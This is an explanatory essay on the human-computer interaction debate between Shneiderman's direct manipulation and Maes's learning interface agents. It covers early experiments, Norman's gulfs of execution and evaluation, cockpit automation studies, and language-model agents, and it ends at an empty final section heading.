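# Direct manipulation versus interface agents: the debate over controlling software or delegating to it

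## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Direct manipulation versus interface agents is a debate in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design software for them, about who should carry out the steps of a task. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that people do best when the screen shows them what they are working on and lets them act on it themselves. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued that computers held too much and changed too quickly for people to do everything by hand, so people would have to delegate some tasks to programs that learn their preferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates at two conferences that year. Still, Maes called agents a complement to good visual interfaces, and Shneiderman favoured automation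 so long as users kept their sense of control.

The debate has outlasted the software that prompted it. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026), a work on software that helps people learn from audio and video, still treats the tension between direct manipulation and delegation as central to interface design for AI.

### From typed commands to direct manipulation

In a command language, the user types instructions in a fixed form and the computer executes them. Shneiderman's 1983 article *Direct Manipulation* takes examples from line editors, programs that showed a document one line at a time. To move up six lines, the user typed UP 6. To replace a word, she typed CHANGE, then the old and new text between slashes, then another command to see whether it had worked. She had to remember each command and its spelling, and the next editor might well spell them differently. Shneiderman used half a dozen editors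 in a week and complained that the letter K kept a file in one and killed it in another.

A graphical interface displays windows, icons and menus that the user controls with a pointing device. On the Xerox Star, an office computer of the early 1980s, users could print a document by dragging its icon onto a printer icon.

Direct manipulation is a style of interaction that meets three conditions. The objects of interest stay visible. The user acts on them physically, by moving, selecting or pressing a labelled button, without having to compose syntax. Each operation is rapid, small and reversible, and its effect shows at once. In 1983 Shneiderman added that beginners should be able to start with a few commands and learn the rest in layers, but his position statement in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, leaves this out.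 The term does not mean the same as "graphical interface". Shneiderman included full-page text editors such as EMACS and vi, which ran on plain text terminals, because the writer could see the page and watch each change happen. A program full of icons may not qualify, for instance if one click starts a long operation that shows nothing and that nobody can undo.

### Agents, and programs that only follow a rule

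"Agent" was a much looser term. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten definitions then in circulation and found no general agreement. One of them, read broadly, covered every program, since every program takes input and produces output. Franklin and Graesser defined an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify because it runs once and stops, and the payslips do not normally change its next input. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that monitored and corrected text as a person typed might well qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, and Franklin and Graesser accepted that result.

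A thermostat is an awkward example of an agent for the debate about interfaces, and Maes used the term more narrowly. In her usage, a software agent is personalised, meaning that it holds information about one user's habits and interests. It also takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. An interface agent is a software agent that helps a person with a particular application, such as a calendar or a mail program. CHI 97's *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), the press release for the second debate, gave the public a simpler description that left out learning. It presented agents as programs that take high-level instructions and act autonomously for indefinite periods.

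The omission matters because a program can act without supervision in two different ways. It can follow a rule in which the user has set both the condition and the action in advance, so that the program only detects when the condition holds. Or it can use whatever evidence it has to choose what to do and whether to do it now, in which case the user has delegated the choice as well as the work. Here, "automation" means the rule and "agent" means the program that makes the choice.

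Writers in the field have not kept to this distinction. Oval, a system by Thomas Malone and Kum-Yew Lai, contained "semi-autonomous agents" that consisted entirely of rules written by the user. More recently, *Agentic Visualization* (Dhanoa, Wolter and colleagues, 2025) places agency on a spectrum that includes rule-based programs. The spectrum probably describes existing software more accurately, but the cruder distinction is still useful for reading the arguments. Many complaints about agents, such as that nobody can tell what they will do next, apply strongly to a program that infers and much less to a rule that its owner can read, although rules also surprise people, mostly when they have forgotten writing them.

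### One mailbox, three arrangements

Suppose a woman receives fifty messages a day and keeps them in folders. She can drag each message into its folder. She can write rules, as Oval's users did, such as one that puts anything from the bank into "Finances". Or she can use a program like the mail clerk in *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993).

The mail agent began with almost no information about its user. It recorded the features of each message she handled (the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line, whether she had replied) and what she did with it. When a new message arrived, the program found the most similar recorded messages, say the closest five, and predicted the action that those cases best supported. It gave more weight to features that had correlated with her past actions. For example, if she had usually chosen a folder based on the sender, the sender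 counted heavily.

The program also computed its confidence in each prediction from how close the matching cases were, how much they agreed and how many were close enough to count. It offered a suggestion if its confidence was above the lower of two thresholds, called "tell-me". When its confidence was above the higher threshold, "do-it", it filed the message without asking and added the action to a report that she could call up. She set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so she could require more confidence before the program did anything hard to reverse.

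The three arrangements ask different things of her:

| | Beforehand | During the task | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drags messages | Create the folders | Look at each message, choose a folder, drag it there | Very little: she saw where everything went and can drag it back |
| Her rules file them | Notice a pattern worth automating and state it in the program's terms | Nothing, for mail that the rules cover | Look for mail caught by mistake; rewrite the rules when her habits change |
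| A learning program files them | File by hand long enough to supply examples; set the thresholds | Accept or ignore suggestions | Read the report, correct errors, adjust the thresholds |

Maes and Kozierok thought that rules demanded too much insight and effort from ordinary users, and the table gives some support to that. But dragging takes more work with every message, rules with every new pattern or change of habit, and the learning program with every error and, above all, with the care she takes in looking for errors. If she reads each line of the report and opens each message to check it, she has saved herself only the dragging. How much work the learning program saves therefore depends on how much of the report she can safely leave unread. Maes and Kozierok could not settle this in their 1993 paper because they had tested the mail clerk only on simulated users.

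The learning program ran on top of an ordinary direct-manipulation mail program and left the mailbox visible. She could even train the learning program by making up a sample message and dragging it into a folder. When she wanted to know why it had suggested something, it could show her the earlier messages it had based the suggestion on.

### Five questions that the debate ran together

Arguments about agents usually involved several questions at once. In his debates with Maes, Shneiderman made five claims in a single objection to human-like interfaces: that they mislead designers, make users anxious, interfere with prediction, reduce control and undermine responsibility. Each claim could be true while the others were false, and each needs its own evidence. The mailbox example is enough to separate the main questions.

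Predictability and control usually go together. Predictability means a user can tell where a message will go, and control means she can stop it or bring it back. Dragging gives her both. With the learning program, she may be unable to predict a particular choice but can still reverse it with one movement of the hand, provided she notices it. An undo command gives her control after the event but doesn't help her predict what the program will do.

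Suppose the program files a bill among the newsletters and she misses the due date. She set the threshold and a programmer wrote the method, but nobody chose that folder for that bill, so it is unclear who is responsible. Shneiderman made responsibility the central issue of the debate. Maes agreed that people should be responsible for their agents, but did not see why the problem was specific to agents rather than common to all software. Greater accuracy would make such cases rarer, but people would still need to decide how to deal with them.

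The 1993 mail agent showed its state through a small caricature in the corner of the screen, which had nine expressions, including alert, surprised, confused and pleased. The agent would file messages the same way without the caricature. Human-like presentation is thus a separate design decision, and an experiment showing that people dislike cartoon faces would provide little evidence about whether they should delegate their filing. Maes pointed out in 1997 that most agents had no such character.

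Delegating to an agent may also weaken the user's own abilities. After a year, she might no longer be able to set up a workable system of folders or find an old message without help. Lanier, a computer scientist and prominent critic of agents, charged that they diminish the people who use them. Maes granted part of this but did not think it mattered much, since a driver who leaves repairs to a mechanic never learns about engines but is free to learn something else. Improving the program would, if anything, add to the worry, because a user with a faultless mail agent has no occasion to practise.

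The last question is which tasks suit which method, and it may account for a good share of the disagreement, as Maes herself said. She saw Shneiderman as working with trained professionals and well-organised data, while she worked with casual users and the early World Wide Web. She had also kept to tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending a dull web page. Maes and Kozierok had set two further conditions for a learning agent. The user's behaviour must be repetitive, or there is nothing to learn, and it must differ from other people's, or a programmer could build in the knowledge once for everybody. Filing newsletters meets all three conditions, but filing court summonses does not, because a mistake could do serious harm even if the user always files them the same way.

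### Language models and the agents built on them

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude uses one to answer what people type. A language-model agent runs the model in a loop. The model receives a goal and produces a next step, other software carries out that step, such as searching the web or changing a file, and the result goes back to the model. The cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) lists four properties, at least some of which such a system should have: it shares initiative with the person, acts in an environment beyond producing text, works over several steps, and gives the person a way to oversee and correct the work. A computer-use agent is a language-model agent that operates ordinary graphical software by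 reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes, as OpenAI's Operator did. If told to tidy the mailbox, it could drag the messages into the folders itself, using an interface designed for people. It would not necessarily be a software agent in Maes's sense, because a program that starts afresh with each request and has no record of its user's habits is neither personalised nor long-lived.

### A short timeline

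- 1981 to 1983: Shneiderman (1981), in *Direct manipulation*, described the style in an abstract dated May 1981, and the full article followed in August 1983. He later gave 1982 as the year he coined the term.
- 1984: Alan Kay, a computer scientist, wrote about agents in *Scientific American*. Maes and Kozierok credit him with introducing the idea of delegating to agents in the interface, along with Nicholas Negroponte, whose book on the subject dates from 1970.
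- 1993: Maes and Kozierok published their learning agents for mail and for scheduling meetings.
- 1995: The magazine *interactions* printed a long conversation with Lanier, whom Maes later named among the critics of agents.
- 1997: Shneiderman and Maes debated at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference in January and at CHI 97 in Atlanta in March.
- 1999: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which person and program can each start or take over parts of a task.
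- 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and typing requests into an empty box became a common way to use a computer again. Faraji (2025), in *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development*, compares its difficulties to the ones that drove the move away from command lines in the 1980s.
- 2025: OpenAI released Operator in January. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people attempt tasks with Operator and Manus, a rival product.
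- 2026: Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, proposed in April that visible controls should accompany the typed request. He still objected to the word "agent", on the ground that only people have intentions.

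## 1981 to 1987: Direct manipulation is named and tested

Shneiderman started with people who were enthusiastic about their software. Most users in the early 1980s tolerated or disliked computers, but a few felt they had mastered a program, expected to remember how it worked and were eager to show it to beginners. One called EMACS "the one true editor". Shneiderman talked with these enthusiasts, examined their systems and looked for shared features. This was a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but it could not test one, because he had no matching set of visible, reversible programs that people disliked.

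### The systems behind the idea

A display editor showed 24 to 66 lines of text, laid out as they would print, and rearranged them as the writer typed. Shneiderman compared using a line editor, by contrast, to looking at the world through a narrow cardboard tube. VisiCalc, a financial forecasting program, offered a worksheet of 254 rows and 63 columns. A user could declare that column 4 held the sum of columns 1 to 3, and the total updated whenever she changed a figure in those columns. Shneiderman admired this small piece of automation, so his idea of direct manipulation allowed from the beginning for rules whose results stayed visible.

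In spatial data management, a user could zoom with a joystick from a map of the world to the Pacific, then to a single ship, then to the ship's structure. If she took a wrong turn, she could back out, losing very little. The developers traced the idea to Negroponte, who was also an early writer on agents.

Shneiderman thought video games were the most successful application of direct manipulation. Anyone who watched Pong for 30 seconds could play it. Players turned a knob or pushed a joystick, so they could not make a syntax error. If they moved a spaceship too far left, they moved it back to the right.

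His favourite example was driving a car. The driver turns the wheel to the left, sees the road shift in the windscreen and corrects the turn. With a command language, she would type LEFT 30 DEGREES and then a second command to find out where the car was. He thought many office systems worked this way. The example compares two ways of driving and doesn't address the choice Maes would later offer, which was closer to choosing between driving and taking a taxi.

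### When the term appeared

Shneiderman used the term in his 1981 abstract, slightly earlier than the 1982 date he recalled. In 1982 he put it in the title of *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation*. The University of Maryland's *About Ben Shneiderman* also dates the principles to 1982, but it dates the August 1983 article to May, so it is weak evidence where the dates differ by only months.

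In his 1981 abstract, Shneiderman listed three techniques: give people a physically direct way to move the cursor or the objects, show a concrete picture that changes immediately, and avoid a command language. He did not mention reversibility. By 1983 he had made it part of the definition, and he advised designers to give each operation a natural inverse or supply an UNDO command. Reversibility would matter in the debate over agents, because a user may be able to undo an agent's choices even when she could not predict them.

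### Why less syntax should make learning easier

Shneiderman claimed that beginners would learn the basics quickly, usually by watching someone more experienced. Occasional users would remember what they had learned, and experts would work very fast and even define new functions. Error messages would rarely be necessary. He explained these effects with his syntactic/semantic model, which he had first developed in experiments on programming.

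A writer who wants to move a sentence to another paragraph first breaks the goal into operations: mark both ends of the sentence, copy it to a temporary store, delete the original, go to the new place and copy it back. This takes semantic knowledge, an understanding of what editing involves, which she can relate to things she already knows and use in other editors. She must then enter each operation in the form her editor accepts, which takes syntactic knowledge, such as whether to type a comma or a slash. Syntactic knowledge is arbitrary, so she learns it by rote and soon forgets it if she does not use it.

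Direct manipulation removes much of the second stage and shortens the first, because she acts on the visible sentence and each action corresponds to a step in the task. Beginners therefore have less to memorise, and more of what they learn is knowledge that lasts. Errors should also fall, because she has no command to misspell. If she moves the wrong sentence, she can see the mistake and reverse it without needing an error message.

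A weakness of Shneiderman's model is that gestures have rules too. A user must know whether to click an icon, hold the button down or drag, and she can't work that out from the task of filing a document. These rules may be fewer than those of a command language, but they are just as arbitrary, so by Shneiderman's own account people should forget them just as easily. He accepted that the model needed refinement and careful tests.

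### Prediction and the sense of control

Visibility and small steps also make a program easier to predict. A user who can see the object knows what her action will affect. If the result appears at once, she can connect it with what she did, and after a few repetitions she knows what to expect. Because she can reverse her actions, she can also learn the program's behaviour by trying things. Shneiderman held that users gained confidence because they began each action, felt in control and could predict the response. He later made this connection in the title of *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*.

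He tied this to an internal locus of control, the psychological term for a person's belief that what happens depends on their own actions. He argued that game players want random events because they want a challenge, whereas people with work to do "apparently prefer" to be in charge. This claim was tentative, and he gave no measurement of the preference.

The same discussion of games contains an early form of his objection to humanlike software, written ten years before Maes and Kozierok gave their mail agent a face. His own and others' studies with schoolchildren had convinced him that continuously displaying the score was extremely valuable. Praise from the machine, such as "You're doing great!", worked less well, and he suspected that users found it annoying and deceptive.

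### The first experiments

Shneiderman's main quantitative evidence in 1983 came from Teresa Roberts's Stanford doctoral thesis, which compared text editors. He reported her finding that experts took half as much time overall with display editors as with line editors. *Experimental Evaluation of the ZOG Frame Editor* (Robertson, McCracken and Newell, 1981) describes her speed test, in which experts made 53 marked corrections to six short documents, the first two for practice. She compared only four editors (TECO, Wylbur, NLS and Wang), so her result could also reflect other differences between those products.

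Robertson and colleagues then gave Roberts's tasks to experienced users of their own display editor, ZED, and analysed the results of four of them. Overall, ZED was about as slow as TECO, the slowest of Roberts's editors. The test was partly to blame, since Robertson and colleagues had to cut the documents into screen-sized frames that were hard to match with the paper copy. To find the other causes, they split the time for each correction into three parts:

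total time = time to read what needs changing + time to press the keys + time to think

For the last part, they allowed 1.35 seconds before each command that earlier actions had not already determined. This formula accounted for most of the time people took, and from it they could see which kinds of correction were slow in ZED. Showing a full page on the screen was not enough to make an editor fast, because speed also depended on the number of keystrokes and decisions.

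Roberts and Robertson had timed experts, but Margono and Shneiderman studied beginners in *A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation* (1987). Their 30 participants had never used an Apple Macintosh or an IBM PC with MS-DOS, which users operated by typing commands. Everyone used both machines, some starting with the Macintosh and others with the PC. After a demonstration and two rounds of practice with written instructions, they created, copied, renamed and erased a file without the instructions.

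| Mean result | IBM PC with MS-DOS | Macintosh |
|---|---|---|
| First practice | 9.37 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Second practice | 5.1 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Test without instructions | 5.77 minutes | 4.80 minutes |
| Errors in the test | 2.03 | 0.80 |
| Satisfaction, on a 7-point scale | 3.80 | 5.37 |

The gain in speed was just under a minute and statistically weak (p < 0.10, where researchers usually require p < 0.05). Errors fell by about 60%, a much firmer result (p < 0.01). The practice times also fit the syntactic/semantic model rather well. With the instructions in front of them, people were almost as fast on the PC as on the Macintosh by the second round. When they had to work from memory, they slowed down on the PC but not on the Macintosh.

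Margono and Shneiderman added a point to the satisfaction score of the machine that a person preferred. Because 18 people preferred the Macintosh and 10 the PC, these extra points explain only about 0.27 of the 1.57-point gap between the machines.

Gestures had a syntax of their own, and half of the participants had trouble remembering when to select, open or drag. Five struggled with the mouse throughout. Copying a file on the Macintosh meant choosing "Duplicate" from a menu, and participants rated it the hardest of the Macintosh operations. The two machines also differed in screen, keyboard and much else, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of interaction style. Margono and Shneiderman warned that frequent users often prefer commands and may work faster with them.

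Karat (1987) likewise found that users performed much better with direct manipulation than with a command language. His formal models of the knowledge each system required failed to predict the size of the advantage because they took too little account of errors. Together with Margono and Shneiderman's results, this suggests that much of the early benefit came from preventing mistakes or making them easy to repair, more than from making correct actions quicker.

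A larger comparison was less favorable to icons. In *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces*, Whiteside and colleagues (1985) measured 76 people of varying experience on seven interfaces in the three styles. The interfaces differed greatly in usability, but style was unrelated to either performance or preference. Usability depended on how carefully each interface was designed, and people had trouble with feedback, help and navigation in every style. An interface that was easy to learn could also be easy to use afterwards.

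Comparing seven interfaces gives better evidence about styles in general than comparing two, where a good example of one style may simply beat a poor example of the other. But the seven interfaces covered three styles, so at least one style had no more than two examples, and the study could easily have missed a moderate average advantage for icons. The 1980s experiments support the modest claim that a well-made direct-manipulation system can spare beginners many errors. They do not show that the style guarantees a usable program or suits experts best, and none of them compared direct manipulation with an agent.

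### What Shneiderman conceded, and what he left undefined

In 1983 Shneiderman admitted four problems with pictures. A picture may not help. In his own earlier experiments, programmers who had a detailed flowchart understood and corrected programs no better than those who had only the code. Users must also learn what an icon means, which can take as long as learning a word. They may grasp the analogy quickly but draw the wrong conclusion about what they can do with the object. Pictures also take up space, and an experienced user would rather see 50 document names in a table than ten icons with abbreviated names. He added that direct manipulation might not suit some complex applications.

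The list omits repetition, which became a large part of the case for agents. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay note in *Instrumental Interaction* that early critics complained about it. A Unix user could combine commands into a script and run it on a thousand files, while someone with a mouse had no general way to repeat an action on all of them. One of Shneiderman's examples suggested a remedy. To program some industrial robots, an operator held the robot's "hand" and guided it through a welding job, and the computer recorded the movements and repeated them. Maes's agents would also learn from demonstration, but they would have to decide which new cases resembled the old ones.

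A more basic difficulty is that Shneiderman did not define "object of interest" in 1983, as Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay point out. The later key publications did not define it either, including the cognitive account by Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985). Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay define it as the conceptual object that a user manipulates to achieve a goal, shown on the screen and relevant to what she is doing. By that standard, much of an ordinary graphical program is indirect. To enlarge some text, a user may have to select it, find a menu command, type a number into a dialog box and click OK. Only the selection acts on the text itself, and she sees no change until she clicks OK.

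Wixon and Good (1987), in *Interface Style and Eclecticism*, had similarly complained that menus stay hidden until someone pulls them down, long files run off the screen, and most real programs mix several styles. In their own research, they reported finding command, menu and iconic systems at every level of usability, but both had worked with Whiteside, so this is probably not independent confirmation. They thought people valued good direct-manipulation programs for letting them forget about the tool while they worked and recover easily when something went wrong. They suggested that other techniques might provide the same qualities, and that continuous speech recognition could do so better.

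By 1987 Shneiderman was writing of "objects and actions of interest", a broader phrase that made it easier to count visible menus and buttons as direct manipulation. The phrase doesn't specify who decides what is of interest. In the mailbox, it might be every message, or only the three that need an answer today. A screen that shows all fifty messages works well for a user who wants to see everything, but badly for one who needs only those three. A program that shows only the three has already selected them for the user.

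Wixon and Good also objected that nobody could say how much direct manipulation a system had. Shneiderman's 1981 abstract had treated directness as a matter of degree, and so did Johnson and Roberts (1989) in *Direct manipulation*, a sidebar to an article on the Xerox Star. They ranked four ways to move a circle, each adding a layer of indirection to the one before: pulling it across the screen with a finger, using a mouse, pressing arrow keys, and typing a command. They expected more direct systems to encourage people to think of software as a tool, and natural-language systems to encourage them to think of it as an assistant or agent. They left open whether users would prefer a tool or an assistant.

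## 1985 to 2001: The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Shneiderman had listed what direct-manipulation programs had in common. Hutchins and colleagues, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, doubted that such a list could explain why these programs felt direct, or why they could also become tedious. They proposed that an interface feels direct when a person needs little mental effort to turn a goal into an action and to judge whether the result meets that goal.

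On this account, directness depends on the task as well as the program. A piano is more direct than a violin for playing only middle C, because a single key produces the note. A violin is more direct for vibrato, because the player's fingers are on the strings, while a pianist can only make hammers hit a piano's strings.

### Two gulfs and two kinds of distance

The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and what the user needs to know to judge whether she has met her goal.

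*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes a refrigerator with both gulfs. One control was labelled for the freezer and another for fresh food, but each seemed to affect both compartments. Norman suspected that the compartments shared a single thermostat and cooling mechanism. The problem of execution was that he had to find the right pair of settings to make only the freezer colder. The problem of evaluation was that the temperatures took 24 hours to settle, and by then he might have forgotten what he had changed.

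Hutchins and colleagues split each gulf into two parts. Semantic distance is the gap between what the user has in mind and what the interface's expressions mean, where an "expression" can be a typed command, a click or a turn of a steering wheel. This distance is large if the user cannot express her intention at all, or needs many steps for something she thinks of as simple. Articulatory distance is the gap between an expression's meaning and its physical form. It is very small when the user moves a mouse to the left to move a pointer to the left.

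The same distinction applies to what the system shows. Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If a gauge shows only the current level, she must read it several times and calculate the rate. Displaying the rate removes that semantic distance. A moving graph of the rate has less articulatory distance than a column of figures, even if both give the same information.

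Replacing a command with an icon may therefore leave the larger problem unsolved. Hutchins and colleagues thought some new direct-manipulation systems had this fault. These systems were engaging at first, but experienced users found that they required too many small actions and decisions.

### A conversation or a world

Most early interfaces worked like a conversation. The user told an intermediary what she wanted, and it acted on objects she could not see and then described the result. The alternative was a model world, in which she acted on visible objects and watched them change. Hutchins and colleagues called the feeling of acting on the objects themselves "direct engagement".

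Direct engagement requires short distances across both gulfs, quick responses and an unobtrusive interface. The user must also be able to use the system's output in her next instruction. On most systems of the time, a file list showed only names, and the user had to type a file's name to delete it. In a model world, the item in the list behaves as the file, so she can pick it up and throw it away. The item can be a word rather than a picture.

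Distance and engagement can vary separately. A model world whose actions are too small for the task gives engagement, but the distances stay long. A high-level programming language shortens the distances by letting the user describe the task in the task's own terms, but it doesn't give engagement because the user deals with an intermediary. Hutchins and colleagues thought such a language might be better than direct manipulation for some classes of task. They did not discuss where agents would fit, but an agent that accepts requests in ordinary language would belong near the high-level languages.

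### Habit, automation and the costs of directness

One passage in the 1985 article, headed "Automated Behavior Does Not Reduce Semantic Distance", concerns the user's own habits rather than delegation to software. An expert in the vi text editor said that he only had to think "delete that word" and his fingers typed "dw". Hutchins and colleagues accepted that this felt direct to him, but they attributed the feeling to his practice rather than to the editor. The gulf was as wide as ever, and he had learned to cross it without thinking. This complicates Shneiderman's starting point in 1983, because he had looked for good design in programs that experienced users loved.

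"Direct Manipulation Interfaces" also discusses high-level languages, which are more relevant to automation. The computer translates a description of the task into small operations, and this reduces semantic distance. But the language becomes less general, so tasks the designer anticipated are easy while others may become impossible to express. Adding more specialised operations helps, but the vocabulary grows until even experts don't know all of it, as had happened with Lisp and Unix. An agent that understands ordinary language partly avoids this problem because the user already knows the vocabulary, though she still can't be sure that the agent will interpret a word as she meant it.

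Hutchins and colleagues also listed several costs of direct manipulation:

- Repetitive operations are usually better left to a script.
- A picture of a file stands for that file, and it is hard to draw "any file of this sort".
- The user's hand has to supply precision that the program could sometimes supply better.
- The interface gives no help to someone who does not understand the task. She may find it easy to connect her data to a statistical test and still choose the wrong test.
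- An interface that copies how people already think may keep them from finding new ways to think.

Several of these drawbacks arise because a user who can only point cannot use language to refer to absent things, whole classes of things or exceptions. Hutchins and colleagues expected direct manipulation to replace many existing ways of using computers, but not conventional programming languages.

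Norman himself was drawn to more intelligent tools. He and his four-year-old son could easily move the parts in *Pinball Construction Set*, a computer program for building pinball games, but their games were bad because balls got stuck in corners and each repair revealed another fault. He wished the tools would "do as I am intending, not as I am doing". But he also warned that a user of intelligent tools can become a bystander, watching operations that nobody has explained. He wanted tools to make their operations and assumptions visible, which people later often demanded of agents too.

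### One task through seven stages

Norman divided the use of a system into seven stages. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the new state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Earlier versions had four stages. Norman did not believe that the mind works in distinct steps, since people skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. The division was still useful for finding where a design helps or hinders the user. A menu, for example, helps people form intentions and specify actions by reminding them of what they can do, but it often makes execution slower.

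The stages can be used to compare direct manipulation with an agent, as in this invented example. A man has 600 files in a folder and wants to delete those more than a year old, except any he still needs. Of the 200 files that old, he still needs 15.

| Stage | By direct manipulation | By asking an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Clear the folder without losing anything he needs | The same |
| Intention | Delete the old files except those in use, which breaks down into sorting, selecting and making exceptions | Have the agent delete the old files except those in use |
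| Specifying the actions | Plan to sort by date, select 200 files, take 15 out of the selection and drag the rest to the trash | Word the request and decide how much to explain |
| Execution | About 18 clicks and one drag | Type a sentence |
| Perception | See the files highlighted, then see them disappear | Read that the agent has deleted 185 files |
| Interpretation | Know that the date column shows when a file last changed, not when anyone last opened it | Find out which date the agent used and what it counted as "in use" |
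| Evaluation | Compare the result with choices he made himself | Check the 185 files in the trash, or trust the report |

With direct manipulation, the articulatory distance is small throughout, because he throws files away by dragging them to the trash. The semantic distance differs between the two halves of his request. Sorting by date comes close to expressing "older than a year", but no action on the screen expresses "still in use", so he has to consider 200 files one at a time. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992), in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, gave the similar example of a Macintosh user who had no single expression for deleting every file whose name ended in "text". They also noted that Karat, whose experiment strongly favoured direct manipulation overall, had found commands better for one type of file-management task.

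The agent narrows the gulf of execution, because the user can describe the whole class of files and the exception in one sentence. But some of that narrowing is only apparent. If the user opens an old tax template once each spring and forgets to mention it, the agent must decide whether the template is in use. Researchers later coined the term "gulf of envisioning" for a related difficulty with language models, working out what to ask for and how to ask for it.

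The gulf of evaluation widens because he now has to reconstruct the agent's judgments after the files are gone. When he selected the files himself, he made each judgment before anything was deleted. The number in the agent's report doesn't help much, because 185 would be correct even if the agent had kept the wrong 15 files. Direct manipulation can also lead to mistakes, because an old logo may look useless in a list of files even though a current presentation loads it from the folder. An agent that searched his documents for links could keep the logo when he would have deleted it.

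A different design would bring the two gulfs closer together. The agent could highlight the 185 files in the folder, show a reason beside each one and wait. He could then click on the template to keep it, making the agent's output part of his next instruction, as in a model world. He would still have to read, but he could concentrate on the doubtful cases. A fixed rule that spared only files opened in the past 90 days would be easier to check, but it would delete the tax template every summer.

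Norman pointed out that people who monitor a continuing process often start in the middle of the sequence. They notice an alarm, work out what is wrong and only then form a goal. A man whose agent cleaned the folder every week would be in much the same position when something went missing.

### Taking back a task in the cockpit

Ballas and colleagues, at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, tested the theory on people who had to take a task back from a machine. They expected an "automation deficit", a temporary drop in performance after a person resumes the task, and predicted that direct manipulation would reduce it.

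The 20 participants came from the laboratory's staff, and two were licensed pilots. Each used a joystick to keep a gunsight on a moving aircraft while judging whether other targets were hostile or neutral. They only had to confirm the computer's judgment of red and blue targets, but they had to judge amber ones themselves, classing an aeroplane as hostile if its speed was 800 and neutral if it was 300. The computer took over the judgments whenever the tracking became difficult and handed them back when the tracking became easier.

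Five people used each of four interfaces. The targets appeared either as moving symbols on a radar picture (low semantic distance) or as rows in a table (high semantic distance). People answered by touching the target on the screen (direct engagement) or by pressing keys. Ballas and colleagues compared response times on the first decision after the handover with those on the seventh, about a minute later.

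| | Touchscreen | Keypad |
|---|---|---|
| Radar picture | Virtually no deficit | Slow at first, faster later |
| Table | Slow at first, faster later | Slow at first and still slow later |

The difference between interfaces was statistically significant among the 12 people retested after four months (p < 0.002), and the first test with all 20 gave similar results. However, the retest averaged only three people per interface. The bottom right cell also shows a weakness in the measure. People who used the table and keypad had little deficit to recover from because they never became fast.

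Across all decisions, the four interfaces did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. Direct manipulation had an advantage only in the busy moments after a handover, and only for some decisions. The deficit was smaller with the radar picture when people had to judge how a target was behaving, but smaller with the table when they only had to confirm a colour, which suggests that a faithful model of the world can contain more than a simple decision needs.

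More direct engagement with one task can also harm performance on another. Just after the handover, people who touched targets on the touchscreen tracked the aircraft less well than people who pressed keys, probably because pointing and steering competed for the same kind of control.

People with the radar picture said they were more aware of the situation when they took over and better able to anticipate the change. These were among five significant results on 24 rating scales. At the usual threshold, about one would be expected by chance.

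Ballas and colleagues thought the results supported the theory, but found distance and engagement hard to define precisely and to separate. The experiment also left out a large part of supervising an agent, which is looking for its mistakes, because the computer always gave the correct answers while it was in charge.

### What the simulated operator added

David Kieras and David Meyer of the University of Michigan later worked with Ballas to explain the deficit using EPIC, a computer model of how long people take to look, decide and move. In *Computational Modeling of Multimodal I/O in Simulated Cockpits*, Kieras (2001) put the deficit for the version with the radar picture and keypad at 1,312 milliseconds, measured to the first keystroke.

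In the model, most of the deficit came from catching up. The operator stopped watching the radar while the computer made the judgments. When the operator resumed the task, several targets might already be waiting. The operator then had to look at the other display and find the most urgent target, and might well inspect the wrong one first. If this explanation was correct, the deficit should depend on how many targets were waiting. Ballas's group therefore ran a version in which only one target needed a decision, some time after the handover. The deficit disappeared, as the model had predicted.

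Kieras's account changed the interpretation of the 1992 result. Ballas and colleagues had expected direct manipulation to help by reducing distance and improving engagement, which would keep people in touch with the automated task. On Kieras's account, people were slow after a period of automation because they returned to a crowded display they had not been watching, not because of the automation alone. A designer could address that problem by handing the task back at a quiet moment, without making the interface more direct.

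The models' predictions depended heavily on the strategy that the simulated operator followed, so the researchers built two models of each situation. One worked as fast as the mind and body allow, and the other followed the instructions simply and without hurrying. Real performance should fall between the two. Kieras, Meyer and Ballas (2001), in *Towards demystification of direct manipulation*, applied this approach to two of the original interfaces that differed in how far they supported direct manipulation. They concluded that so many psychological mechanisms interact in direct manipulation that informal reasoning cannot reliably predict how well an interface will perform. In the file-deletion example, too, nobody could tell from the table of stages how long the man would need to word his request or check the trash.

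Ballas also tried a sound that seemed to come from the target that needed attention first. People responded faster throughout the task, and the deficit shrank somewhat. Kieras could reproduce the improvement only by assuming that the sound drew the operator's eyes to the target by reflex, though delays had kept the group from collecting all its data.

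## 1984 to 1997: From the imagined digital butler to agents that learn

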